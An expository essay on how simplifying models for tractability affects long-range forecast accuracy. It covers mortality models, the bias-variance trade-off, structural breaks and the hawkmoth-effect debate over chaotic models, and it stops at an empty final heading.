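# Does simplifying a model for tractability make long-range forecasts less accurate?

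## What does it mean to simplify a model, and how is a long-range forecast judged?

A forecasting model is a description of part of the world that a forecaster can calculate with. Demographers use such models to forecast death rates, economists to forecast growth, climate scientists to forecast warming, and a smaller, newer group of researchers to forecast progress in artificial intelligence. They all know more about their subject than their models contain. They leave some of it out because it hardly matters, and some because they could not do the calculation with it included. For forecasts ten years or more ahead, it is hard to say how much accuracy they lose by leaving out things that do matter, and the research on this question is scattered.

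Death rates make a clear case. Smoking, income, medical discoveries, health care and epidemics all affect how many people die at each age, and they affect one another too: richer countries buy more medicine, and healthier workers earn more. Nobody can write down all of those relations, and anyone who did would have to forecast every cause before forecasting a single death. In 1992 the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter put something much smaller in their place:

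ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) · k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, a(x) is the usual level of the log death rate at that age, and k(t) is a single index of mortality for the whole population. b(x) measures how strongly the rate at age x responds to changes in the index. The index combines the effects of every cause of change in mortality. Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023) observe in *Thirty years on* that k(t) is almost always linear in time, so the forecaster extends the line and calculates death rates from it.

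The method became dominant in its field. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, showed that it is a special case of a random walk with drift, a rule that adds the same average step to the latest value every year, plus noise. They also proved that its curve of death rates across ages eventually becomes unrealistic. For example, suppose 65-year-olds die at a rate of 1% a year and 70-year-olds at 1.5%, and the first rate falls by 1% annually and the second by 2%. The forecast looks plausible after five years, but after about forty it starts to show a lower death rate for 70-year-olds than for 65-year-olds.

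### What forecasters leave out, and why

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls the part of the world that a model represents its target system. For Lee and Carter, the target system was mortality in the United States. The Encyclopedia distinguishes two ways a model can depart from its target. A modeller can leave properties out, as when an astronomer tracks only the positions of the planets, or distort them, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless.

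A tractability simplification can take either form. What marks it out is the motive: the modeller believes that something matters, and leaves it out or alters it anyway, because nobody can solve, run or fit the fuller model. (To fit a model is to set its numbers so that it matches data, or matches a larger model.)

It is easy to misread why a modeler made a simplification. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, describes an economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero. The economist may mean that trade is too small to affect the question, or that the model applies only to countries that hardly trade. The zeros may also be there to make the mathematics manageable, or as a first step that a later version will undo. If trade really is negligible, the zeros will barely affect the results, but there is no such assurance if they are there for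 the mathematics. Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, who brought the idea of a tractability assumption into this debate, holds that such assumptions are not even approximately true, and that anyone who wants realistic theories will want to relax them.

Simplifications meant to be temporary often stay in place. *The Price of Virtue*, Cherrier's history of tractability in economics, describes "tractability traps", in which economists' temporary shortcuts become convention. It also distinguishes theoretical, empirical and computational tractability. Roughly, a fuller model may be intractable because nobody can solve its equations, because there is too little data to fit it, or because computers are too slow to run it. All three problems depend on the available tools, so a simplification that was unavoidable in 1960 may now be only a habit.

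Forecasters often simplify models in the same few ways. They drop variables, as Lee and Carter did by leaving smoking out of their equation. They average over units, as when a macroeconomist uses one "representative" household to stand for all the households in a country, although rich and poor spend differently. They assume linearity, so that doubling a cause doubles its effect. Cherrier cites the economist Roy Harrod, who in 1934 used straight-line demand curves to solve a problem about two competing firms and noted that other shapes made the mathematics less tractable.

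Modellers also treat changing rates as constant. Robert Hall, another of Cherrier's cases, assumed that productivity grows at a constant pace, against the evidence, in order to measure how far firms' prices exceed their costs. Modellers also leave out feedbacks, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. A climate modeller who takes a path of emissions as given leaves out a feedback, since a hotter world may have a different economy and emit a different amount.

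### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Parameter error occurs when a forecast misses because the numbers in the model are wrong. If a demographer estimates the yearly step in k from a decade with several bad influenza seasons, the mistake affects every later forecast. More data will usually shrink parameter error. Structural error occurs when the equations have the wrong form, so the forecast would miss even with the best possible numbers. The crossing death rates are an example, because the equation gives each age its own constant pace of decline, and any set of unequal paces eventually produces an implausible curve.

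*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) writes the gap between a computer model and the physical system as a sum of two terms:

gap(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x, θ)

where x stands for the conditions and θ for the model's adjustable numbers. The term α comes from the simplifications and stays the same whatever θ is. The term β comes from wrong values of θ and vanishes when they are right. Observations reveal only the total, so the two are hard to tell apart, and a modeller can push θ to a false value at which β happens to offset α.

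Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, worked with an atmosphere model that has 34 adjustable numbers. These represent processes too fine for the model to simulate directly, such as the formation of rain in warm clouds. Structural error appears in two ways. Sometimes an observation lies outside anything the model produces under any setting. Sometimes the model can match each observation separately, but no one setting matches them all, so a better fit to temperature brings a worse fit to rainfall. When Yang and colleagues let their procedure tolerate structural error, the estimated numbers shifted towards values that compensated for it. They therefore left the worst-affected variables out of the fitting. They also warn against fitting to global averages, because opposite biases in different regions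 can cancel out and make the average look accurate.

A simplified model may match the past closely only because a wrong parameter value makes up for a missing cause. The match then lasts only as long as the missing cause keeps behaving as it did. However, a simpler model has fewer parameters to estimate, so there is less room for parameter error, and this gain can outweigh the loss of realism.

### Simon's two ways out

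Management scientists in the 1950s had to recommend actual decisions using desk calculators and whatever data a firm had. Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes their two options. They could simplify the world until they could compute the best decision, or they could keep more of the real world in the model and accept a decision that was good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

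Simon's own example was a factory that must plan production before it knows its sales. The full problem was intolerably heavy to compute, so Simon and three colleagues assumed that all the costs were quadratic. A stripped-down version shows what this buys. Let the cost of producing x when sales turn out to be S be c(x − S)². The expected cost is then

c(x − E[S])² + c · Var(S)

where E[S] is the average of the possible sales figures and Var(S) measures their spread. The spread adds a constant that the factory can do nothing about, so the best plan is simply x = E[S]. The manager needs one number and can forget the rest of the probability distribution. But the quadratic form also makes a shortage exactly as costly as a surplus of the same size. If a customer who finds the shelf empty never comes back, the factory should make more than average sales, and nothing in the rule would reveal it.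 The plan is optimal in the simplified world and, as Simon put it, at best satisfactory in the real one.

A forecaster faces the same choice between an exact solution to a simplified model and an approximate answer to a more realistic one. A trend line has an exact solution and precise-looking error bands, but both apply only to the simplified model. A forecaster who tries to account for the many interacting causes gets a rough simulation or a considered guess.

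Simon's lecture also discusses Milton Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions. Friedman argued that a theory is realistic enough if its predictions are good enough for the purpose in hand, or better than those of rival theories. His example was the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. Simon replied that the law predicts well only in conditions where it is realistic to ignore air resistance. This seems right, and it is a bigger problem for long-range forecasting than for physics, because a physicist can check whether air resistance matters for a given object, but a forecaster in 2026 cannot check whether the causes left out of a model will still have little effect in 2050.

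### Scoring a forecast

Applying Friedman's test requires a way to measure whether forecasts are good enough. The usual measure is mean squared error, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over many forecasts. Squaring makes an error of 20 count four times as much as an error of 10. The result means little without a benchmark. The standard minimum benchmark is the no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value.

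Suppose a quantity is now 100 and a trend line projects 130 in twenty years. If the outcome is 120, the trend's squared error is 100 and the no-change forecast's is 400, so the trend is more accurate. If the outcome is 112, the trend's squared error is 324 and the no-change forecast's is 144, so the no-change forecast is more accurate even though the trend had the direction right.

Many forecasts come with a range and a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if ranges given as 80% likely contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Calibration is necessary, but the width of the ranges also matters, because calibration is easy to achieve with useless forecasts. For example, someone giving 80% ranges could be perfectly calibrated by making them extremely wide four times out of five and extremely narrow the fifth time.

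To avoid waiting thirty years to score a forecast, forecasters run backtests. For example, they use only the data available in 1990 to forecast 2020, then compare the forecast with what happened. A backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the method's designer knows what happened after 1990 and may have let that influence the choice of method. Long horizons also allow few tests. A century of annual data contains only three non-overlapping thirty-year periods, and the early ones have little earlier data for fitting a model.

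In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters often stated their forecasts too vaguely to judge and seldom attached probabilities. Even when a forecast is precise, the facts needed to check it can be hard to find, and most of the exercises offer no baseline for comparison. Very few studies had a design that could show which factors, such as simplification, affect accuracy.

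### Forecasts that depend on their inputs

Some long-range statements about the future are projections, which depend on assumptions, for example about technology and the economy, that may or may not come true. The National Centre for Climate Services' *Projection*, a Swiss glossary entry that reproduces the wording of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), distinguishes projections from predictions on this basis. The sets of assumptions are called scenarios, and the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* classifies them as neither predictions nor forecasts. According to the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone labels it "most likely".

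A projection can be wrong even when its model is sound. For example, a model might predict half a degree of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. If its users assume emissions of 2,000 billion tonnes, they will project one degree of warming. If the world then emits only 1,200 billion tonnes and warms by 0.6 degrees, the projection is 0.4 degrees too high, even though the model gives exactly 0.6 degrees for the true emissions. A rival model that overestimates the response, at 0.6 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes, would have projected the correct warming if its users had assumed emissions of only 1,000 billion tonnes. Comparing only projected and actual warming would then rank the worse model higher.

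Rerunning a model with the inputs that actually occurred is the fair way to test its equations, but not always the fair way to judge the forecast. A government that built sea walls for one degree of warming bears the consequences of the whole error, whether it came from the equations or the inputs. And sometimes a fuller model would have calculated the input itself, as when the modeller has left out a feedback. An error in that input is then a result of the simplification.

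### Three comparisons

Evidence about simplified models comes from three different comparisons, and writers on forecasting often slide from one to another.

One way to judge a simple model is to compare it with a complex one. Emulators, small models fitted to reproduce the output of large ones, are the purest example. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the IPCC's definition of emulation, which concerns only how well the simple approach reproduces the complex model's behaviour. An emulator that does this perfectly also reproduces the large model's biases. Comparing forecasting methods only with each other has the same limit, because the simple method may be more accurate than the complex one while both are less accurate than a no-change forecast.

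Another way to judge a model is to compare its forecasts with what happened. A model whose forecasts came close has passed a real test, but a richer model might have come closer still. A simple model that missed badly may have missed by less than any available alternative. We therefore can't tell how much accuracy was lost by simplifying unless we also have a rival model's forecast.

The last comparison is between a model and unaided judgement, the estimate of an informed person who uses no explicit model. A crude trend line can beat expert opinion because the experts are poor forecasters, and a fuller model might still beat the trend line. If experts do better than a simple model, they may be considering causes that the model omits, or they may just have seen more recent news.

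None of these comparisons quite answers the question. Forecasters simplify for tractability because the fuller model cannot produce a forecast, so there is no fuller forecast to score. Researchers can only compare the simple model with a more complex one that still runs, and then argue about how far the result applies to the fuller model.

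## When can a simpler, less true model forecast better?

Statisticians have a standard formula for weighing the realism that a simpler model loses against the parameter error that it avoids. Imagine that history could run many times, with the same causes at work but different luck, and that a forecaster fitted the same model to each version of the past. The expected squared error of the forecasts then splits into three parts:

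expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the variation in the outcome that nobody could predict, even with the true model and exact numbers. The other two sources of error can be defined by imagining the model fitted to many versions of the past, each giving slightly different parameter values and so a different forecast. Bias is the gap between the average of these forecasts and the average outcome, while estimation variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average. Structural error shows up mostly as bias, and parameter error mostly as estimation variance. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy should therefore accept some bias whenever it adds less error than the reduction in estimation variance removes.

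Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, used the split between bias and variance to separate explanation from prediction, which researchers often confuse. Researchers who want to explain something try to minimize bias, because a biased model misstates the causes. Those who want to predict try to minimize the combined error from bias and variance, and sometimes accept a less true model in return for more precise predictions. Shmueli notes that navigators kept using Ptolemaic astronomy long after astronomers had shown it was false.

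Shmueli works through a case with two causes, in which the true relation is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

Dropping x₂ instead of fitting both causes tends to improve predictions when the data are very noisy, β₂ is small, x₁ and x₂ move together, the sample is small, or x₂ has varied little. Suppose floor area and number of rooms both affect house prices. Large houses usually have more rooms, so a model with floor area alone picks up most of the effect of rooms as well. With thirty sales, the forecaster can barely tell the two effects apart, and estimating both mostly adds error. With thirty thousand sales, estimation variance is almost zero, and leaving out the number of rooms only makes predictions worse.

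Wu, Harris and McAuley, whose 2007 result Shmueli reports, put the condition into one inequality. Dropping q causes lowers the expected error when

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The left side is the estimation variance the forecaster avoids, which is the noise variance σ² times the number of causes dropped. The right side is the squared bias summed over the sample, counting only the part of the dropped causes' effect that the remaining causes cannot account for.

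This inequality does not depend on whether the fuller model is hard to compute. A forecaster who drops a cause because there is too little data to fit it has probably met Shmueli's conditions. But one who drops a cause because nobody can solve the equations may be dropping something strong and easy to measure, which would make the forecast less accurate. Truth also still matters for prediction. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) points out that a model that predicts poorly is more likely to have misrepresented or missed something important.

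### A quantity that drifts

Suppose a quantity rises by m a year on average, with a random shock each year that has standard deviation s. The shocks are independent and permanent, so each one shifts the level in all later years. A forecaster has seen T yearly changes and must forecast the level h years ahead.

The no-change forecast ignores the drift. It misses by hm, the drift it left out, plus the sum of h future shocks, whose variance is hs². Its expected squared error is

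h²m² + hs²

The fitted trend takes the average of the T past changes and extends it for h years. It has no bias, but the average has a variance of s²/T, and the forecaster multiplies any mistake in it by h. Its expected squared error is

h²s²/T + hs²

Both methods' errors include the noise term hs², to which the no-change forecast adds bias and the fitted trend adds estimation variance. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derive the same expression for the fitted trend. They credit Sampson (1991) with finding that the error variance of the fitted trend's forecast grows with the square of the horizon when the sample length is fixed.

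With s = 2, T = 25 and h = 25, the noise term is 100. If the true drift is 0.3, the no-change forecast adds a squared bias of about 56 and the fitted trend adds an estimation variance of 100. The square roots of the totals give typical errors of 12.5 for the no-change forecast and 14.1 for the fitted trend, so the false model is more accurate. If the true drift is 1, the squared bias is 625 and the no-change forecast's typical error rises to 26.9, while the fitted trend's stays at 14.1.

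Subtracting one formula from the other gives the difference between the methods:

h²(m² − s²/T)

The no-change forecast is better whenever m is below s/√T, which is 0.4 here. The horizon cannot change the sign of the difference. It only multiplies its size, by the square of the number of years:

| Years ahead | No-change, drift 0.3 | No-change, drift 1 | Fitted trend, either drift |
|---|---|---|---|
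| 5 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 26.9 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 20.6 | 52.0 | 24.5 |

It is tempting to think that a longer horizon favours simplicity, because there is more uncertainty. In this example a longer horizon only raises the stakes. A forecaster who wrongly ignores the drift hardly notices at five years, and has more than twice the error of the fitted trend at fifty. (In chaotic systems, a small mistake in the equations can grow much faster than this.)

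The threshold s/√T is also the standard error of the estimated drift, the typical size of the error in estimating it. So leaving out the drift improves forecasts when the drift is smaller than that error. This rule is hard to use because the forecaster does not know m. When m is 0.3, about a third of all samples will give an estimate below −0.1 or above 0.7. It is therefore hardest to tell from the data whether to drop a parameter when dropping it might help.

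A forecaster can hedge by extending only half of the estimated drift. At 25 years, the typical error is then 11.8 if the true drift is 0.3, which is lower than with either method, and 16.8 if the true drift is 1, which is slightly higher than with the full trend. This compromise has as many parameters as the fitted trend but gives the data less influence over the forecast.

Modern machine learning uses the same method on a huge scale. A model with more parameters than observations can forecast well if its fitting procedure penalises large parameter values. As modellers add parameters, the error often rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Kelly and colleagues used this pattern to argue for a "virtue of complexity" in forecasting stock returns, which others have disputed. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) accepts that double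 descent is real, but reports that the large model forecasts no better than one that always predicts a constant return. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) found that one choice of settings earned about 7% a month in 2005–2019 and 0.5% a month in 1975–1989. These are short-term forecasts of noisy markets, so they offer little guidance on forecasts for 2050. They do suggest that the number of parameters is a poor way to predict which of two models will be more accurate.

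### Does the formula hold for real quantities?

The fitted-trend formula has passed a fairly demanding backtest. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied it to the logarithm of the cost of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes up to then and extended it, producing 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

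With only five changes to learn from, most of the expected error at long range comes from estimating the trend badly. Twenty years ahead, the formula gives 20 units of squared error from future shocks and 80 from the trend estimate. The actual errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies for independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that part of one year's shock carries over to the next. They expected the carry-over to differ between technologies but used the same value for all of them. They accepted this bias because the individual records were so short that separate estimates would have made the forecasts worse.

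Farmer and Lafond also found that errors fell as they used more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, the most they could test properly. This is expected if the rate of progress is fairly steady. But their selection of technologies makes trends look more reliable than they are. They started with 66 and kept those whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster working in the middle of that record could not have known which trends would last. The test also supports the trend only in comparison with the trend's own expected errors, and Farmer and Lafond think methods using additional data, such as patents or production, would probably do better.

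### When the trend itself changes

The formulas above assume that the drift stays constant. Suppose instead that it is 1 throughout the 25-year sample and falls to 0 just after the sample ends. The no-change forecast then has a typical error of 10, all of it noise. The fitted trend still extends the old growth rate, which adds 625 to its squared error and brings its typical error to about 28.7. That is nearly three times the error of the no-change forecast, even though the fitted trend described the past much better.

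The no-change forecast does well here because the drift happened to move to zero, the value it always assumes. If the drift had risen from 1 to 2, the fitted trend's error would again be 28.7 and the no-change forecast's would be 51.0. So one break is not enough to show that simple methods are generally safer.

Economists have studied such breaks for decades because economic models often fail after them. In *Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Clements (2001) assume that models are wrong in many ways and that economies both evolve and suddenly shift. Under these assumptions, nobody can prove that including the true causes will improve a forecast. They contrast this with an older theory, in which the model that best describes the past also forecasts best. That theory relies on the less believable assumptions that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays the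 same.

Hendry and Clements list nine sources of forecast error and identify the worst as a shift in a constant term, such as the average level of a series or its average growth rate. Changes in how strongly one variable responds to another usually do much less damage if the variable fluctuates around zero.

Simpler methods often forecast better when a series' average shifts. Suppose a series has averaged 100 for decades, with independent yearly fluctuations of 5. Forecasting the long-run average gives a typical error of about 5. The no-change forecast does worse, at 7.1, because it carries last year's fluctuation into next year's forecast. If the average then jumps to 120, the long-run average is wrong by about 20 every year until the forecaster re-estimates it. The no-change forecast makes one large error, then starts from the new level the next year.

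Many economic models pull their forecasts back towards a normal level, and they fail in the same way as the long-run average. After that level shifts upward, such a model predicts a fall year after year. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that this happens even if the model's equations exactly described the economy before the shift.

Simplicity alone does not make a forecast accurate. Hendry and Clements attribute the success of simple methods to adaptability, and give a straight line fitted through the whole record as an example of a simple method that forecasts badly. Such a line need not pass through the latest value, and it treats every departure from trend as temporary. Clements and Hendry's 2000 paper includes a simulation in which the departures are permanent. When the line was fitted to 100 periods of data, the reported standard error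 of its growth rate was about one-twelfth of the true one. A forecaster using it would be far too confident about the long run.

A more adaptable rule is to predict that the next change will equal the last one. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, explain that the latest change already reflects any recent break and every cause at work, including causes unknown to the forecaster. However, the latest change also contains last year's shock.

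That drawback is tolerable for someone who forecasts one year ahead and revises annually, but it ruins a 25-year forecast. In the drift example, extending a single year's change over 25 years gives a typical error of 51, because the forecaster multiplies one random shock by 25.

Long-range forecasters therefore have to average over several years, which brings back the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the drift fell from 1 to 0 five years ago and the forecaster does not know it. A trend fitted to the last 25 years mostly reflects the old drift. Fitting only the last five years removes that bias, but the trend is then estimated from just five noisy changes. For a forecast 25 years ahead, the typical error is 24.5 in both cases. If the break happened ten years ago, the typical error is somewhat smaller with a ten-year window (18.7) than with a 25-year one (20.6).

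This adaptability helps only with breaks that have already happened. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, which compares several ways of choosing a model, finds that no-change forecasts reduce accuracy when there is no break or when the break comes after the forecast. Hendry and Clements report that three common types of economic model, some more adaptable than others, do equally badly on average when a break follows the forecast. They conclude that the possibility of future breaks is no argument against models that include causes.

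The case for frugal methods is weaker at long range. Someone forecasting next quarter mainly has to worry about whether something has just changed, but most of the breaks that matter over the next thirty years will probably happen after the forecast is made, when no method can adapt to them. Frugal methods can lose their advantage even within three years. In a comparison at Norway's central bank that Hendry and Clements cite, crude extrapolation did better up to four quarters ahead, but the bank's large model did better at twelve.

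### A cause that is missing from the data

Leaving out a cause often does little harm as long as its average stays the same. Castle and colleagues show that the forecasts then stay unbiased, though the omission adds to their errors. Suppose a region's harvest falls by half a tonne per hectare for each extra degree of summer heat, and its summers have always averaged 20 degrees. Forecasts that ignore temperature will be too high in hot years and too low in cool ones, but right on average. If summers then warm to an average of 24 degrees, the forecasts will be two tonnes per hectare too high on average.

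This forecaster could at least have estimated the effect of heat, since some past summers were hotter than others. The theory doesn't help with a cause that was absent throughout the record and becomes decisive later. Such a cause makes the right side of Wu, Harris and McAuley's inequality zero, so dropping it seems to bring a gain with no downside, however large its effect would be if it occurred. The inequality measures errors under the conditions in the sample, but the forecast is for different conditions.

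More data do not solve this problem, and can make it harder to see. In the drift example, suppose that a new cause appears ten years after the forecast and adds 3 a year from then on, or 45 by year 25. With 25 years of past data, the forecaster's formula gives a typical error of 14.1 for the fitted trend, but the true typical error is 47.2. With 100 years of past data, the formula gives 11.2 and the true figure is 46.4. The extra 75 years barely improve the forecast, but they make the forecaster more confident. Forecasts of real economies show signs of such overconfidence too. Lunsford and West (2024) report in *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* that fifty-year ranges from their simplest model, which should have contained 68% of outcomes, typically contained 28%, even for fairly stable variables.

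Data from other technologies can partly make up for the gap. Farmer and Lafond included several technologies whose trends changed abruptly, and their error distribution reflects those changes. They used it to estimate about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, without having to name any cause that might stop the decline. But the method works only if the new cause resembles, in size and frequency, the surprises that hit other technologies in the past. It would not account for an unprecedented cause, or one that affected every technology at once.

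A forecaster who expects such a cause has to estimate its effect from theory or judgement. Leaving the cause out amounts to assuming its effect is zero, so if the timing is right, a guessed effect reduces the bias whenever it has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. The past data cannot show whether a particular guess meets that condition.

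## Can a small error in a model's equations ruin a distant forecast?

In a forecast that extends a trend, a small error in the yearly step adds up slowly. In some other systems, each step multiplies the error, so even a tiny one can ruin a forecast within a few steps.

The better-known problem is a small error in the starting point rather than in the equations. In a system that is sensitive to initial conditions, two almost identical starting states lead to very different later ones, which is known as the "butterfly effect". *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, illustrates this with the logistic equation, a formula for population growth. Sequences that start at 0.4 and 0.4001 stay close for about ten steps and then diverge.

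Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. If it rains in 300 of the 1,000 runs in this ensemble, they give a 30% chance of rain. The runs spread out at longer horizons, so the forecast becomes vaguer, but its probabilities remain sound as long as the equations are right.

A group centred on the London School of Economics argues that errors in a model's equations are worse than errors in its initial conditions, because ensembles offer no protection against them. Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect in 2013, because hawkmoths are better camouflaged and less photogenic than butterflies. Thompson and Smith argue in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that a model's equations can be arbitrarily close to the correct ones and its solutions can still be far off. If that were true in general, nobody could defend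 a tractability simplification by saying it changes the equations only slightly.

### Two equations for one pond

The best-known demonstration comes from Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. They imagine a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let one generation take a week. A forecaster models the pond with the logistic map:

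next r = 4r(1 − r)

A pond that is 10% full will be 36% full a week later. One that is 90% full will also drop to 36%, because of overcrowding. The real pond follows a slightly different rule:

next r = 0.9 · 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The forecaster's model leaves out the last term and gives the first one full weight, which hardly affects a one-week forecast. The error is largest, at 0.005, when r is about 0.853 and the model gives 0.500 instead of 0.495.

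Now start both rules with the pond exactly 30% full, so that there is no error at all in the initial conditions:

| Week | Model | Real pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 34.7% |
| 11 | 16.6% | 90.5% |

Under the logistic map, a small error doubles each week on average. An error of 0.005 after one week would reach about 0.64 after eight, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. Improving the equations enough to make the error a thousand times smaller would delay the forecast's failure by only about ten weeks.

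Frigg and colleagues were more interested in probabilities. They picked a starting state at random, surrounded it with an ensemble of 1,024 points, and ran every point forward under both rules. Then they divided the range into 32 equal bins and counted the points in each. The model's distribution and the true one overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they were almost entirely separate. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, a shorter account by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, describes the same result as a simple bet on whether the pond would be more or less than half full. The model put nearly all its probability on less than half, when the pond was almost certain to be more than half full. Someone who used the true rule with the same 1,024 points would have had good probabilities throughout.

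To check that the result did not depend on an unusual starting state, Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,048 random starts. They compared each pair of distributions using relative entropy, the average of ln(model probability / true probability), weighted by the model's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions agree. A value of 7 means that the model's probabilities were typically about 1,100 times too high for the fish population levels to which it gave high probability. Eight weeks ahead, almost half the pairs scored 7 or more, and only about a quarter agreed well.

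Even the four-week forecasts were bad enough to bankrupt a casino that used them to set its odds. The casino offered bets on which bin the pond would be in four weeks later, at odds of one divided by the model's probability. If the model gives a bin 1% and its true chance is 5%, each £1 staked on it returns £5 on average. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and knew nothing the house didn't. Each bet a tenth of their wealth on every outcome whose odds fell in a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven had increased their money at least tenfold and two were broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave 2,048 such casinos £1 million each, most failed within a few rounds and the last failed after 40. Bradley and colleagues report that gamblers made no consistent gains against a house that used the true equation.

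The casino is a harsh test because a few badly underestimated outcomes can bankrupt it, but insurers face a similar risk when they sell cover against events that their models treat as rare. The casino did better when the forecaster set a minimum probability for every outcome. With a minimum of 5%, two of the seven winners still made money, and with a minimum of 20%, nobody did.

The two clouds of points could separate only because they were still narrow, which matters a great deal for other applications. If the forecaster had been much less sure of the starting population, both clouds would have filled most of the range before the structural error could push them apart. Aksoy studied the same map with both starting-value and structural errors in *A Monte Carlo approach to understanding the impacts of initial-condition uncertainty* (2024). According to *Study showing how small errors in observations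 and models can impact predictability*, a summary from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, forecasters need to give their ensembles starting differences of the right size and understand how the two kinds of error interact.

### What the stability theorems cover

A single fish pond proves little about other systems, so Frigg and colleagues turned to the mathematics of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its possible histories. More exactly, it must be possible to turn the old histories into the new ones by continuously stretching the space of possible states without tearing it.

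A pendulum with friction eventually comes to rest, and still does if the friction changes slightly, so it is structurally stable. A frictionless pendulum swings forever, but the slightest friction would eventually stop it, so it is structurally unstable.

If two numbers are enough to describe a system's state, there is always a structurally stable system arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that this is not true in higher dimensions, where whole regions of possible systems contain no structurally stable one. Frigg and colleagues concluded that modellers should assume their nonlinear models are structurally unstable until they can argue otherwise. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof that this instability would make probability forecasts go wrong, and called that inference a plausibility argument.

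In the main reply, *An antidote for hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) argue that the theorems do not support such a general warning. One reason is that Smale's theorem implies only that some systems cannot be approximated by stable ones, not that most systems are unstable. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, an outside assessment of the dispute, confirms that the theorem allows whole classes of stable climate models.

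The theorems also don't show how large forecast errors will be or how fast they will grow. Errors in a chaotic system grow at a characteristic rate, such as doubling every week, but structural instability implies no particular rate. A forecaster who ignores a tiny amount of friction will predict a pendulum's next ten swings almost perfectly but will be badly wrong about its position after a year. Structural instability alone doesn't show whether a forecast for 2050 is more like the ten-swing forecast or the one-year forecast.

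Nabergall and colleagues add that the theorems Frigg and colleagues cite do not apply to the logistic map. Those theorems concern systems that can run backwards as well as forwards. The logistic map cannot, because a pond that is 36% full might have been either 10% or 90% full the week before. In fact, the real pond and its model are equivalent in the sense that the theorems use. Both rules stretch each half of the range over the whole range, and a continuous relabelling of the fish densities turns every history under one rule into a history under the other. So the forecasts failed even though the two systems have the same overall pattern of histories. They failed because of ordinary chaos, which magnified a small error in the rule just as it magnifies a small error in the starting point.

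Another objection is that the largest one-step error is a poor measure of how close two models are. Suppose one rule leaves a quantity unchanged and another adds 0.005 a week. Starting from the same value, their predictions differ by only 0.005 after one week, but after 200 weeks they are a full unit apart, the whole width of the pond's scale. Calling the model "close" because its one-week error is small therefore assumes much of the argument's conclusion.

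The revised version of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) argues that in some cases model error seems to destroy forecasting skill faster than ordinary chaos does. It leaves open how common such cases are. Nabergall and colleagues want modellers to settle that question one model at a time.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reply that all the criticisms from Winsberg and various co-authors fail. They restate their thesis as a conditional: if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to produce probabilities that are fit for decisions. This is more careful than the slogan about being arbitrarily close to the correct equations, but a forecaster still needs to know whether a particular model is unstable and, if so, when the limit starts to matter.

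Lam thinks instability can matter even without a number for the size or speed of its effects, since a model might settle into a qualitatively different kind of behaviour from the real system, which would make its forecasts useless. But Lam also thinks it is hopeless to demand proof of structural stability from every model, as this would probably disqualify most climate models. Modellers can reasonably ask instead whether the particular result they intend to use is stable enough for their purpose.

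### Paths and averages

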